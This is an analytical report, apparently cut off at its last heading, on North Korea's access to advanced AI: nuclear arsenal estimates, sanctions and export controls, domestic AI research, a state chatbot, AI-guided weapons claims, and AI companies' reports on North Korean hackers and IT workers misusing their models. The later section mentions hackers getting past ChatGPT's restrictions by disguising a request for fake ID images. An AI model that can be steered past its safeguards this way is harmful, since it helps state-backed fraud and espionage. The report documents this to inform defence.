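# Advanced AI in North Korea and Other Sanctioned Nuclear-Armed States: Access, Export Controls and Great-Power Help

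## The states, the technology and the sanctions

North Korea (the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) is a poor and isolated state that has built nuclear weapons in defiance of the United Nations. Its leader, Kim Jong Un, also wants artificial intelligence for his armed forces, and two great powers on his borders, Russia and China, could help him get it. The United States and its allies try to prevent this with sanctions and with export controls, which are rules that forbid sending goods, software or technology to certain countries or users, or require a licence to do so. It is disputed whether such rules can keep advanced AI out of North Korean hands, and whether Russian or Chinese help makes a nuclear war more likely. Advanced AI here means large general-purpose models at or near the best available, as distinct from much cheaper small models that do one job, such as picking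 out a tank in a photograph.

Russia has a plain motive to help North Korea. *Evaluating Russian Support for North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, calls the relationship transactional. By its figures, North Korea has sent Russia 16,000 soldiers, 15 million artillery shells and hundreds of ballistic missiles and launch systems for the war in Ukraine, and reportedly supplied half of Russia's artillery shells in 2025. Technology is one way Russia can pay for this support. The paper adds that if the war ends and Moscow wants better relations with the West, Russia could easily turn against the North Korean nuclear programme again. The two countries also don't trust each other much. In a 2023 Microsoft tally of North Korean hacking against national defence industries, 14 per cent of the recorded attacks hit Russian organisations,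 more than in any other country.

### North Korea's arsenal

The North Korean government does not disclose how many warheads it has, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*. Most outsiders use the estimate by Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They think that by January 2026 North Korea had probably assembled around 60 warheads and had enough fissile material (the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion) for at least 90. Nearly all of the 60 would be lower-yield, single-stage fission weapons, and only a few would be thermonuclear.

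Several other published figures turn out to be the same estimate. The Federation of American Scientists also gives about 60, but Kristensen and Korda do that count too. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) still gave about 50 warheads and material for up to 90, and credited unnamed nongovernmental experts. Those numbers match the ones RUSI takes from the Nuclear Information Project, the Federation programme where Kristensen and Korda work.

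The other estimates vary widely. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said "a few dozen" in April 2026. In August Donald Trump told reporters that North Korea had 57 weapons, and the next day South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament that the number was usually put at 80 to 120. Ahn later said his range came from a private research institute, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). The highest estimate is from Lee Sang-kyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a South Korean defence think tank. According to Jung's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (2025), he put the arsenal at 127 to 150 weapons and projected about 200 by 2030 and more than 400 by 2040.

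Part of the gap comes from what each estimate counts. Kristensen and Korda separate the warheads they believe exist from those the country could build. Lee works forward from production rates for fissile material, so his number is closer to what the country could build. Most of the rest comes from uncertainty about uranium. Nobody outside North Korea knows how many centrifuges it has run, or for how long. In an appendix to the same yearbook chapter, researchers of the International Panel on Fissile Materials can only place the stock of highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025 between 330 and 1,860 kilograms.

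Lee attributes 115 to 131 of the weapons to uranium. Even if the uranium stock were at the top of the range, each weapon could hold only 14 to 16 kilograms, well below the IAEA's benchmark of 25 kilograms of uranium-235. His 15 to 19 plutonium weapons would share a stock that the panel's researchers put at about 40 kilograms, or little more than two kilograms each, compared with about six in the Nagasaki bomb. Skilled designers can use less than those benchmarks, and North Korea has kept producing fissile material since the start of 2025. Still, Lee's count requires both a large stock and designs that use little material, while the lower estimates require neither.

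The dispute over today's number may soon matter less than the rate of production. After Kim visited a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon in June 2026, VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in verifying arms agreements, estimated that the country could produce about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That is enough for about 13 weapons a year at the IAEA's benchmark, or 25 at Lee's implied 15 kilograms per weapon. If the plants run at full capacity, North Korea could within about five years produce as much material as its present 60 warheads contain.

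More is known about the missiles that could carry the warheads, because North Korea tests and parades them. Kristensen and Korda list more than 100 launchers for the Nodong, a medium-range missile that can reach Japan, and perhaps 50 for older Scud types. They give no launcher count for the newer short-range missiles, which burn solid fuel and so are easier to maintain and move. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency counted ten or fewer intercontinental missiles in 2025 and thought there could be 50 by 2035. US intelligence agencies judge that these missiles can reach all of the United States, but Kristensen and Korda know of no public evidence that North Korea has an operational nuclear warhead for them.

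The weapons that would most change the nuclear balance are unfinished. South Korea's military intelligence judged in December 2026 that the North's hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on the way down to evade missile defences, were still in development, and that its first nuclear-powered submarine was in the final stages of construction, The Korea Times reported in *N. Korea appears to be nearing exterior completion of nuclear-powered sub* (2026). The submarine judgement concerns the hull, and nobody outside North Korea knows whether it contains a working reactor. Shin Jong-woo of the Korea Defence and Security Forum expects the vessel to enter service around mid-2027 because North Korea has displayed what looks like shielding for a small reactor, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea's first nuclear-powered submarine in final construction stage, Seoul says*. Lee had said a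 year earlier that the reactor would take at least a decade, unless Russia secretly helped. A submarine that can stay hidden for months would give Pyongyang a firmer second-strike capability, meaning the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. So one act of great-power assistance (equipment, data, training, money or diplomatic protection from a major power) could alter the nuclear balance without any AI, which matters when judging how much AI adds.

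### What a state needs for AI

To develop an AI capability, a state needs chips and the electricity to run them, a model, people who can build or adapt it, and data. How much of each it needs depends on whether it wants to train a large model, run one that somebody else trained, or make a small one for a single task.

Training builds a model. Thousands of chips process an enormous amount of text or images and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. The chips must exchange results constantly for weeks, so they must be close together, with fast links and a steady power supply. Inference runs the finished model, using the fixed parameters to answer each request. Meta, for example, trained its Llama 3.1 model in 2024 on more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while a compressed copy of the finished model fits on one server with eight. At roughly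 10 kilowatts per server, the training servers drew some 20 megawatts before cooling, while one running copy draws about as much as eight average American homes. Llama is also an open-weight model, so anyone with enough hardware can download its parameters and run it.

Analysts now commonly measure compute, the chips and processing power available for AI, in H100-equivalents. They convert a mixed stock of chips into the number of H100s with the same total performance.

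Inference at scale takes many chips because one server can handle only a limited number of requests at a time. That might be enough for a ministry with a few dozen analysts, but thousands of automated hackers working around the clock would need many servers. A shortage of chips therefore still limits how much a state can use a model, even when it has enough chips to run one. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of data, takes more compute than answering a question and far less than training from scratch.

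Small models need far less computing power. A model that recognises vehicles in drone footage may have a few million parameters, about a hundred thousand times fewer than Llama's 405 billion. One engineer can train it on a consumer graphics card in hours or days, and it can run inside the drone on a phone-class processor. The scarce input is data, because the model learns only from labelled pictures of the right vehicles, taken from the right angles and in the right weather. An army at war collects such pictures every day. North Korea's army last fought a major war in 1953, so access to Russia's war could be a source of AI for the country as well as of money.

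Kim Sang-bae, a professor of international relations at Seoul National University, applies much the same division to the North in *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*. He argues that the country cannot develop leading models because it lacks advanced chips, data and electricity, but that it reportedly uses older server chips, consumer graphics cards and mobile processors to analyse reconnaissance images, track targets and control drones. His newspaper column gives no source for the hardware, but the claim is technically plausible because those tasks do not need better chips. He says the North gets outside help from Russia, China and openly published software, with China contributing mostly through joint research and exchanges of researchers.

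The ingredients also differ in how easily a government can withhold them. Chips are physical goods that a few companies make, so governments can control them through customs checks and licences. Visas and university rules can keep people apart. Licences can't recall a model once its developer has published it, because it is a file that others can copy.

### How restricted each state is

The comparison covers four nuclear-armed states, and the law treats each differently. Russia is under sanctions and also supplies North Korea. Pakistan, a poorer nuclear state, faces restrictions on particular organisations but no general embargo. The warhead figures below are from Kristensen and Korda, for January 2026.

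| State | Warheads | Main restrictions | What follows for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | About 60 | UN sanctions since 2006, binding on every member state; a near-total US embargo | No lawful route to advanced chips; UN limits on scientific cooperation |
| Russia | About 4,400 | Heavy sanctions by the US, the EU and their allies since 2022; none by the UN | Advanced Western chips come through middlemen, if at all |
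| China | About 620 | US controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment; US lists of named companies | Approved buyers can get some older chips; China makes its own chips and models |
| Pakistan | About 170 | No country-wide embargo; US lists name companies and institutes tied to nuclear and missile work | Listed bodies need licences that they rarely get; others trade under ordinary rules |

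Renting chips over the internet is harder to place in such a table. When the US government reopened sales of some older AI chips to China in January 2026, it attached conditions on remote use. The US law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, lists the places whose users the conditions restrict: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Pakistan is not listed, but the conditions also apply to any Pakistani body on the US Entity List of restricted organisations. They cover only chips sold under the January 2026 rule.

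North Korea's position is formally by far the worst of the four, but how bad it is in practice depends on its neighbours. Apart from the fortified border with South Korea, its only land borders are with China and Russia, so the two states that could help it are also the two whose customs checks matter most.

### Resolution 2321 and the end of the UN panel

The UN restriction that bears most directly on AI is paragraph 11 of *Resolution 2321* (2016), which the Security Council adopted in response to North Korea's nuclear test of September 2016, the fifth of its six tests so far. It requires all member states to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with people or groups that North Korea officially sponsors or that represent it, except for medical exchanges. All fifteen Council members, including Russia and China, voted for the resolution (UN Security Council meeting record, 2016).

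Paragraph 11 has two exceptions, and AI falls under the looser one. Cooperation in nuclear science, aerospace and aeronautical engineering, or advanced manufacturing can go ahead only if the Council's sanctions committee decides, case by case, that it will not contribute to the nuclear or missile programmes. The committee works by consensus, so any Council member can block a project. This strict list, drafted in 2016, does not include computer science. For fields not on the list, the cooperating state makes the judgement itself and only has to notify the committee in advance. A Russian or Chinese university that wanted to work with North Koreans on image recognition would therefore need its own government to make that judgement and notify the committee.

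Paragraph 10 narrows the gap somewhat. It clarifies an earlier ban on specialised teaching that could help the weapons programmes, and names advanced electrical engineering among the banned subjects. The Council left the list open, so a strict government could include machine learning. Russia has shown no sign of wanting a strict reading. RUSI notes that in their June 2024 treaty, Russia and North Korea promised cooperation in science and technology and agreed to promote joint research.

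By then Russia had also forced the closure of the Panel of Experts, which had investigated violations for the sanctions committee since 2009. The Security Council had renewed the panel's mandate unanimously every year until Russia vetoed the renewal on 28 March 2024. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The eight-member panel stopped work on 30 April (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024, *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*).

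Russia's representative told the Council that the sanctions were "losing relevance", that they burdened the population without bringing talks any closer, and that the panel had become a Western weapon that relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. The American representative said Russia vetoed the renewal because the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations over the previous year. The timing supports the American account. Russia had accepted the panel for 14 years, through several rounds of failed diplomacy, and objected only after North Korean ammunition had started to arrive. South Korea's representative compared the veto to smashing a security camera to avoid being caught. He also said Russia would accept a renewal only with a one-year expiry date on the entire sanctions regime. China did not defend the panel either, and its representative argued that sanctions should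 not be indefinite.

The sanctions and the committee remained in place. To replace the panel, eleven countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024. By May 2026 it had published one report on military cooperation between Russia and North Korea and another on North Korean cyber operations and IT workers, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Some Council members appear to think the MSMT lacks the authority of a body created by the Council. That view has some merit, because the old panel included experts from Russia and China, and its findings had to survive scrutiny from hostile colleagues. Neither country takes part in the MSMT, so its members are freer to accuse Moscow, but Moscow can dismiss their findings more easily.

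### Three kinds of escalation

Outside help or AI could raise the risk of nuclear war through three kinds of escalation, which strategists distinguish by what the people involved intended. Deliberate escalation means raising the level of violence for its expected effect, as if North Korea fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at a port to halt an invasion. Inadvertent escalation comes from deliberate acts whose effect on the other side nobody foresaw. India risked this in May 2025 when it used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda believe also have nuclear missions. Accidental escalation comes from error, malfunction or an unauthorized act, and it could have begun in March 2022, when India launched a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake.

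Neither Indian case led to nuclear use, and in 2025 both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. Inadvertent escalation is a particular worry on the Korean peninsula because many North Korean missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. An enemy who only wants to stop conventional missile fire may destroy part of the nuclear force, and Kim could mistake that for the start of an attempt to disarm him. A defender also cannot tell which type of warhead an incoming missile is carrying.

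Many people's greatest fear is that AI will enter nuclear command and control, the people, rules and communications used to order, carry out or prevent a nuclear launch. Kristensen and Korda write that AI now clearly contributes to many of these systems around the world. They say the working assumption is that it helps with support tasks such as predictive maintenance and training simulators, and stays out of launch decisions. They call this an area of growing uncertainty, and all nine nuclear-armed states keep these systems secret.

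### Evidence from a closed state

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* reports that in August 2026 IAEA staff identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by matching state media photographs of Kim's June visit with satellite images of the building under construction. They could work out that the hall had room for up to 28 centrifuge cascades but could not measure its output. In April, before the photographs appeared, Grossi had said that the increase in production was "not easy to calculate" without a visit (Euronews, 2026). So even for a large building with cooling units on the outside, the best-equipped observers depend on satellite images and on photographs the state chooses to release, and the resulting warhead estimates run from a few dozen to 150. AI is much harder to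 observe, because satellites cannot see a downloaded model and a few dozen servers would fit in an ordinary office. What outsiders know about North Korean AI comes from partial sources: the state's own displays, which are propaganda; the logs of foreign AI companies, which cover only their own services; court cases, which begin with smugglers who got caught; and reports by governments that are parties to the dispute. A claim about what the country can do is only as reliable as its source, and sources that repeat one another, as the warhead counts do, count as one.

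## What North Korean publications and weapons displays show

The easiest evidence to get is what North Korea itself releases. Its scientists publish in journals at home and abroad, its companies print flyers for their products, and state media photograph Kim Jong Un beside new weapons. Much of what outsiders know of this material comes through 38 North, a North Korea monitoring programme at the Stimson Center, an American think tank. Scientists write for readers who can check some of the work, but they leave out anything secret. State media do cover the weapons programmes, though they show only the parts that impress.

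### What the journals contain

In *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, published by 38 North in January 2024, Hyuk Kim surveyed domestic work going back to the 1990s and found that most of it addressed civilian problems. North Korean scientists used AI to forecast air pollution and droughts, to monitor vibration in hydroelectric turbines and, during the pandemic, to check whether people were wearing masks properly. The state founded an AI research institute in 2013, many universities opened AI programmes from 2018, and a 2019 constitutional amendment made "informatization" an official aim of the economy.

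North Korean companies also advertise AI. In one flyer, the Yalu River Technology Development Company offers security cameras that run neural networks and claims joint research with companies from more than 20 countries. Hyuk Kim treats those partnerships as unproven, which seems right, since a firm looking for customers has reason to exaggerate them.

He read two sensitive papers more closely. In one, Ho Il Mun and So Chol of Kim Il Sung University studied with colleagues how to arrange fuel in a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor. The core holds fuel with different levels of enrichment, and a bad arrangement lets some of it overheat. Ho and So used a genetic algorithm, which starts from a set of possible arrangements, scores each one, combines and randomly alters the best, and repeats until the scores stop improving. They reported that their version found good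 arrangements faster than the others they compared it with. The paper appeared in a foreign journal, *Annals of Nuclear Energy*, so outside referees had reviewed the method.

Hyuk Kim wants analysts to watch the pair because they also study burnup, the change in fuel as a reactor consumes it, which determines the amount and quality of plutonium in the spent fuel. The link to weapons is weak. The paper concerns 1,000-megawatt reactors, the size of the two that foreign governments promised North Korea under a 1994 agreement but never finished. The country's weapons plutonium comes from a small graphite reactor that burns natural uranium, so there are no enrichment levels to arrange. Genetic algorithms also date from the 1970s and have little in common with large general-purpose models.

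In the other paper, published in 2022 in the North Korean journal *Information Science*, Ri Jong Hyok and Hwang Chol Hyon applied reinforcement learning to wargaming. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions in a simulated setting, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually learns to choose actions that earn more. Ri and Hwang didn't explain what their agent was or what battlefield it fought on, but they did publish how they calculated the reward. It depended on whether the agent won, what share of its shells hit the enemy and what share of the battle it survived, which teaches an agent to save ammunition and stay alive.

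Hyuk Kim infers that Ri and Hwang had real artillery fights in mind. He also points to one of their references, a Chinese paper on simulating air combat whose lead author, Jian Yao, belongs to a military institution and has written on missile defence. The inference may be right, but the evidence fits a non-military purpose almost as well. The citation shows only that Ri and Hwang had read Yao's paper, which is in an ordinary engineering library. Their title describes the setting as a "combat game", and the same rewards would suit a computer game about tanks. Hyuk Kim calls the simulation embryonic, and even on his reading, the agent learns to fight a gun battle, a much narrower task than advising a commander about a war.

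Ri's other work may matter more, because it suggests how foreign technology could reach North Korea. A publication database lists a Ri Jonghyok at Kim Il Sung University who wrote papers with Chinese scientists between 2018 and 2020. One co-author worked for China Unicom, a telecoms company under US financial restrictions. This may be a different Ri, since only the name matches and Ri is one of the most common Korean surnames. In 2023 this Ri published a paper on transfer learning, the technique behind fine-tuning. Hyuk Kim worries that a researcher could take a foreign model that detects objects in aerial photographs and retrain it on pictures of military vehicles. The researcher could receive the original model by email, without it passing through customs, and rent the chips for retraining from a foreign cloud company.

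### 161 papers in seven years

Seven months later, in 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research*, Hyuk Kim tried to measure how much of this research involves foreigners. He compiled about 800 AI terms from North Korea's legal standards for AI vocabulary, which follow the international ones, and from the index of an AI textbook, leaving out terms that many other fields share, such as "knowledge base". He then used the list to search Scopus, a large database of peer-reviewed literature, for papers from 2017 to 2023 with a North Korean author, and removed South Korean institutions that the database had mislabelled as North Korean.

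He found 161 papers, about 23 a year. That put North Korea 145th among 160 countries, roughly level with Togo and Eswatini. China ranked first, with about 860,000 papers that matched the same terms.

Hyuk Kim acknowledges that his count is wrong in both directions. His list includes statistical methods that researchers use in many other subjects, so some of the 161 papers have little to do with AI. The database also leaves out North Korea's domestic journals, so the count misses the wargaming paper, the most military piece of research in his earlier survey. He concludes that North Korea lags far behind in academic AI research, and these errors are too small to change that conclusion. But a low rank in publishing is weak evidence about whether the country's engineers can use models that other people have built, which takes much less science.

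Roughly 70 of the papers, more than two in five, had a co-author at a Chinese institution, though not all of these papers were strictly about AI. Several of the most active partners, including Northeastern University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, are in northeastern China, close to the North Korean border. Some of the Chinese universities are on the US Entity List because of their ties to the Chinese military. Hyuk Kim found no sign that the joint work had a direct military use.

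He does conclude that cooperation persisted despite Resolution 2321, the 2016 ban on scientific cooperation. It did, but a publication date is weak evidence of a breach. His example is a 2017 paper on running electric motors without position sensors, by two North Koreans, a professor at Northeastern University in China and a scholar at the University of Detroit Mercy in the United States. The motors were intended for industrial robots, though similar ones drive drones. The same four people had published a related paper in 2016 with some of the same Chinese grants, so the project probably began before the ban. An early start can't explain a June 2019 paper on software that reads printed Chinese characters, which a scholar at George Mason University's campus in South Korea wrote with two colleagues in Pyongyang. But a list of authors doesn't show whether a government had approved the work and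 notified the sanctions committee, as the resolution allows.

Scientists in the most sensitive jobs, such as those in military intelligence, probably don't publish at all. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) relays reports that the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the military intelligence agency behind much of the country's hacking, is setting up AI units such as Research Center 227 near the universities that train its hackers.

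South Korean scholars who look at strategy instead of counting papers also describe a serious effort under severe limits. Yoon Hun-hee (2025), in *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략*, a study of North Korea's cyber and AI strategy under Kim Jong Un, argues that the state deliberately develops the two fields together, using data from cyberspace to train AI models and the models to improve cyber operations. Yoon also finds that North Korean researchers are short of data because the national network is closed, and that they lack energy and good hardware.

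### The graphics cards

In studies from November 2025 and June 2026, the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a research institute funded by the South Korean government, examined the hardware listed in North Korean machine-learning papers. It found old Nvidia cards, the Tesla P100 and the RTX 2070. Nvidia introduced the P100 for data centres in 2016 and the RTX 2070 for gamers in 2018. These findings give some support to Kim Sang-bae's unsourced claim that the North uses older server chips and consumer graphics cards.

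Much of the press misnamed the card. Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* and Particle.news' *South Korean Report* both called it an "RTX 2700". Nvidia has never sold a card by that name, and somebody probably swapped two digits of "2070". Particle.news also credited some of the research to a "Pyongyang Lee University", which looks like a machine translation of the Korean for a university of science.

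The headlines also went further than the study, presenting its forecast as something already happening. According to the summary in MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025), INSS found published North Korean research on face recognition, tracking several objects at once, artificial speech and identifying accents. The researchers had designed lightweight methods that need little power and data. INSS warned that such systems could speed up cryptocurrency theft if hackers added them to their existing tools.

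The cards are slow. At Nvidia's published peak speeds, one H100 does as much AI arithmetic as nearly 50 P100s or about 16 RTX 2070s. A laboratory with ten P100s and ten RTX 2070s would have less computing power than one H100. That is enough for the lightweight methods that INSS describes and for running small open models.

A hardware list covers only the machine used for one experiment, so it doesn't show how many cards a university has, let alone the country. The card may not even be in North Korea, since the computer in a joint paper may belong to the Chinese co-author. A scientist with access to a smuggled H100 would also have good reason not to mention it in a paper that foreign intelligence analysts read. So the lists give only a lower limit on North Korea's hardware. They show that American embargoes haven't kept out a gaming card sold in shops all over the world, which isn't surprising,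 but they can't rule out better chips.

### The chatbot

On 17 November 2026 the North Korean educational channel Ryongnamsan TV showed a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom. Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, states that Kim Il Sung University's AI Technology Research Institute built the chatbot with Phurunhanul Trading, a Pyongyang software company, and exhibited it at an IT fair in the capital in October. Reuters took these details from Martyn Williams's analysis of the footage for 38 North. Most other newspapers and websites did the same, so their articles count as a single source.

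In early 2025, a state video showed the university's researchers studying a program about GPT-4, a model made by the American company OpenAI, and one researcher spoke of finding "ways to make it our own", according to Asia News Network's *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use*. It is unclear whether they could use ChatGPT itself. Regime Watch's *National Exhibition of IT Successes Continues in DPRK* (2025) records that at the October 2025 IT fair, the university's AI faculty exhibited a cloud computing system that state media said it had developed by itself.

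Fountain of Wisdom looks much like ChatGPT and answers questions on science and technology in Korean and English. Exame's *Coreia do Norte apresenta chatbot que proíbe perguntas sobre política* (2026) describes an on-screen history that included questions about Unity, a foreign tool for making video games, and about which medicine to take for a headache. Before it replied, the program labelled the user's request a "factual knowledge question". Williams thinks this was done by a classifier, a component that sorts questions before they reach the main model and could screen out forbidden ones. The footage doesn't prove that the classifier blocks them.

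A notice at the bottom of the chatbot's screen tells users not to ask "questions with socio-political content or uncultured questions" and holds them responsible for malicious use. Kim Min-jung, who directs a technology strategy centre at INSS, told Radio Free Asia (*North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation*, 2026) that the government wants to satisfy people's curiosity through a channel it controls before they turn to foreign media. That may be the plan, but nobody has shown that ordinary citizens can use the chatbot.

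A banner at the fair described the chatbot as a generative model of "our style", the usual North Korean phrase for something home-made. Williams thinks it more likely that the developers put their own interface on a foreign open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, though his evidence is circumstantial. 38 North knows of no large data centre in North Korea where anyone could train such a model from scratch. According to Kim Min-jung, adapting a published model takes only a few older chips, of the kind INSS found in the papers. The adapted model would run without an internet connection, which suits a country that keeps its citizens off the internet.

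The on-screen notice is another clue. Williams reads it as a hint that the model can answer questions about more than science, according to New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom*. A model trained on much of the foreign internet, unlike one trained only on approved North Korean textbooks, could produce politically dangerous answers, so its new owners would have good reason to warn users off politics. But a North Korean university might well put the same notice on any computer program, given how harshly the state punishes unapproved ideas.

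Some evidence also suggests that North Korea has AI expertise of its own. In June 2026, researchers at the State Academy of Sciences published a paper on a scaled-down version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They trained it on Korean text and built it into a system that reads handwriting. Kim Min-jung cautions that this doesn't show they downloaded OpenAI's parameters, since anyone can program the published design and train it from scratch. They could therefore train a small model themselves, though it would give much poorer answers than Gemma or Qwen, and nobody outside the country has been able to test how good the answers are. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* says that the chatbot might retrieve passages from approved documents and that Chinese AI companies could plausibly have helped. It offers no evidence of such help, and the developers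 wouldn't have needed it because they could have downloaded Qwen.

Fountain of Wisdom was most likely adapted from an open-weight model, but this is still a guess. Asking it a few dozen questions would probably settle the matter, because an adapted model tends to keep recognisable traits of the original. The broadcast shows only that a North Korean university has a chatbot that works, or at least works well enough to be shown on television.

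### AI drones and missiles

The military claims are harder to check, because photographs can't show software. In March 2025 Kim Jong Un supervised a test of suicide drones, which crash into their targets and explode. State media said the drones used AI and quoted Kim as saying that unmanned equipment and AI should have top priority in modernising the armed forces, according to Reuters' *North Korea leader Kim Jong Un touts AI suicide drones, early-warning aircraft*. He also inspected reconnaissance drones that could supposedly detect targets on land and at sea. The published photographs prove that a test took place with Kim present, but they don't give the location, as the caption in Nover's *North Korea preps new kamikaze drones* notes.

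From the outside, a drone with a human pilot, a drone flying to fixed coordinates and a drone that recognises its own target look the same until they hit. AI is useful in the last few seconds, when jamming may have cut the pilot's radio link and the drone has to follow the target by itself. A small model can do this, so the claim that North Korean drones use AI is plausible. In June 2026, researchers from Kim Chaek University of Technology presented work at a conference in Russia on spotting small objects in aerial images in real time, according to Albeu's *North Korea launches its first AI chatbot, strictly limiting its use*, which retells the Radio Free Asia report. The published research and the weapons claims support each other, though nobody has tied that research to a particular drone.

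Korea Daily's *Not just nukes* reports that Kim watched another drone test on 18 September 2025 and called for the rapid development of newly introduced AI technologies, then opened an arms exhibition a few weeks later. In February 2026 the ruling party's congress approved a five-year defence plan that calls for unmanned weapons with AI. These orders are good evidence of what Kim wants. They also suggest that the work wasn't finished, since a leader who already had many such weapons would have less need to demand them.

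A February 2026 paper from 38 North described North Korean work on autonomous systems and suicide drones, some of it still at an early stage. The Institute for the Study of War judged in its *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026) that North Korea had not yet demonstrated a long-range strike drone, even though a former Ukrainian intelligence chief had said a year earlier that Russia was helping the country with its drones.

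In May 2026 North Korean state media extended its AI claims to missiles, announcing a test of tactical cruise missiles with AI "terminal guidance". It said the missiles could hit targets 100 kilometres away and were for artillery units near the South Korean border, which would put Seoul within range. Analysts thought this was the first time North Korea had publicly claimed to use AI in a missile, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, citing Reuters.

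A cruise missile flies most of its route on inertial sensors and satellite navigation, and terminal guidance corrects its aim at the end. Older systems do this by comparing the camera's view with a stored picture of the target area, as the American Tomahawk did in the 1980s. With automatic target recognition, the missile carries a trained model that looks for a type of object, such as a rocket launcher, which may have moved since the planners chose the aim point. Yang Uk of the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, thought the announcement referred to this kind of recognition. Hong Min of the Korea Institute for National Unification thought the North had probably added it to an existing digital guidance system, and that nobody could judge from the announcement how sophisticated the result was. None of the AI weapons claims, from the drones to this missile, concerns who has the authority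 to launch nuclear weapons.

The North's other new weapons give some reason for caution. Cha Du-hyeogn (2025), in *최근 북한의 재래군사력 건설과 동아시아 안보 구도에의 영향*, a paper on the conventional build-up, pointed out that nobody had verified the performance of its new tanks, submarines and destroyers, or even confirmed that their key equipment was on board. Yang Uk (2025), in *북한의 2025년 군사활동 평가*, a review of the North's military activity that year, thought its ability to strike at short range had improved dramatically and that the lessons of Ukraine had made it more dangerous to the South. But he noted that Pyongyang had failed to put up the four reconnaissance satellites it had planned, and so couldn't find targets for itself. Better recognition in the last seconds of flight doesn't solve that problem. The problem hardly matters for strikes on air bases or ports, whose positions are on any map, but a missile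 aimed at a mobile launcher still needs a rough location to search.

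## What AI companies and investigators have seen North Korea use

North Korean hackers and remote workers use some of the best American AI models without owning the chips that run them. With a laptop and an account, they send requests over the internet to the AI company's servers, which do the computing. The chips stay in the company's data centre, so customs officers have nothing to intercept. Few people inside North Korea have internet access, but the state sends many IT workers abroad, where they can use an ordinary connection.

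With this kind of access, unlike with a smuggled chip or a downloaded model, the company can examine North Korean users' requests and close their accounts at any time. The requests are also evidence of what North Koreans do with AI when they aren't presenting their work to the public.

### From the first bans to early 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI published the first report together in February 2024. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) described a North Korean group, which the company calls Emerald Sleet, that had used OpenAI's models to look up experts on North Korea and draft text for deceptive emails. OpenAI closed the group's accounts.

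In January 2025 Google reported that North Korean hackers had used its chatbot Gemini to seek information about South Korea's military and to steal cryptocurrency. The next month OpenAI banned several accounts that had produced false CVs, job profiles and cover letters, according to Asia News Network. The accounts seemed to belong to a scheme in which North Koreans take remote programming jobs under false names and send their pay home. OpenAI said it couldn't determine the users' locations or nationalities, but it linked them to North Korea because they behaved like people Microsoft and Google had already described.

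The fullest account of the scheme is in the *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It found that 61 per cent of the workers' activity involved the parts of websites that visitors see, 26 per cent general programming, 10 per cent interview preparation and 3 per cent server-side work. About 80 per cent of the use was consistent with the worker already having a job.

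Anthropic concluded that these workers couldn't write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude. The regime had previously trained them for years at its best universities, which limited how many it could send out. Anthropic thinks AI has removed that limit. It banned the accounts and improved its tools for matching known traces of North Korean operations with activity on its service.

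The conclusion about skill is probably too strong. Workers who can do the job unaided have less reason to ask for help, so the logs likely overrepresent the least skilled. Anthropic also found the accounts by starting from public reporting and tips from other companies, so it was looking at people who had already attracted attention.

Other disclosures concern espionage. In September 2025 Genians, a South Korean security firm, reported that the hacking group Kimsuky had sent military agencies malicious emails with AI-made pictures of identity cards. According to The Korea Herald's *NK hackers used AI to target S. Korean military*, Genians thought the hackers had made the pictures with ChatGPT, getting past its restrictions by making the request look innocent.

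In February 2026 Google said another group had used Gemini to research defence and cybersecurity companies, including particular jobs and their salaries, according to The Hacker News' *Google Reports State-Backed Hackers Using Gemini AI for Recon and Attack Support* (2026). Google conceded that such activity blurs the line between ordinary professional research and preparation for an attack. A real recruiter might ask the same questions, so the text of a request won't always reveal the user's purpose.

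### Eight groups by October 2026

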